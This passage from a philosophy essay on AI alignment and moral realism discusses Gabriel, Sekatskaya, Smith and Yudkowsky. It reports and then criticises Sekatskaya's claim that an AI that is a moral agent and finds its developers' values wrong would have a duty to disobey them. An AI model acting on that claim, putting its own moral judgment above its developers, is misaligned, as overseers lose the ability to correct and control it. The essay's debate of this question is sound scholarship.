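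Gabriel wants limits that would stop an AI system from supporting an oppressive practice such as slavery, even where the practice is popular. But a society's own beliefs might not supply those limits. He could appeal to a wider consensus or to the veil of ignorance, but a realist would ask whether those might be mistaken too. Even the claim that developers should choose principles fairly is a moral claim. It is much less controversial than most, which is a good practical reason to start from it but does not make it true.

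### A system that discovers moral truth

If there are moral truths, an advanced system might find them without relying on our beliefs. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, compares morality, as realists see it, with mathematics, where a correct proof leads to the same theorem whether a human, an AI system or an extraterrestrial discovers it. If moral truths are real in that sense, she sees a decent chance that humans and AI systems would come to share moral values. She also thinks that a system that was a moral agent, and that found its developers' list of values to be wrong, would have a duty to disobey them.

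The comparison with mathematics leaves out that mathematicians can settle disagreements by checking a proof line by line. Nobody has a comparable way to check that an act is wrong. A system that learned morality from human writing would be learning from people whose values were shaped by natural selection, so its agreement with us might only reflect that shared source and not be independent evidence that we are right.

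A further objection is that a system could know every moral truth and still not do what is right. Sekatskaya says that recognising an obligation does not force anyone to meet it, and that people can break moral laws but not physical ones. Yet she writes that, if realism is true, a future AI that is a genuine moral agent will align with objective values whatever its designers want. That follows only if such an agent would necessarily care about what is right.

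Philosophers who accept the link between moral judgement and motive that Smith described would say that it is. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* notes that many realists have wanted more than true moral statements, and quotes Allan Gibbard on the "conclusive to-be-doneness" that we seem to assume when we decide how to act. Perhaps a system that recognised such a property would be moved by it. But a system could also predict which acts are right without caring whether they are done, just as an atheist can predict which acts a church will forbid. Refusing to call its predictions moral judgements would not make the system any safer.

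Yudkowsky recalls making a related mistake at sixteen. He misunderstood how morality works and thought that to create a friendly AI he only had to build a very powerful self-improving system and release it. If knowing what is right doesn't motivate a system to do it, developers have to build that motivation in.
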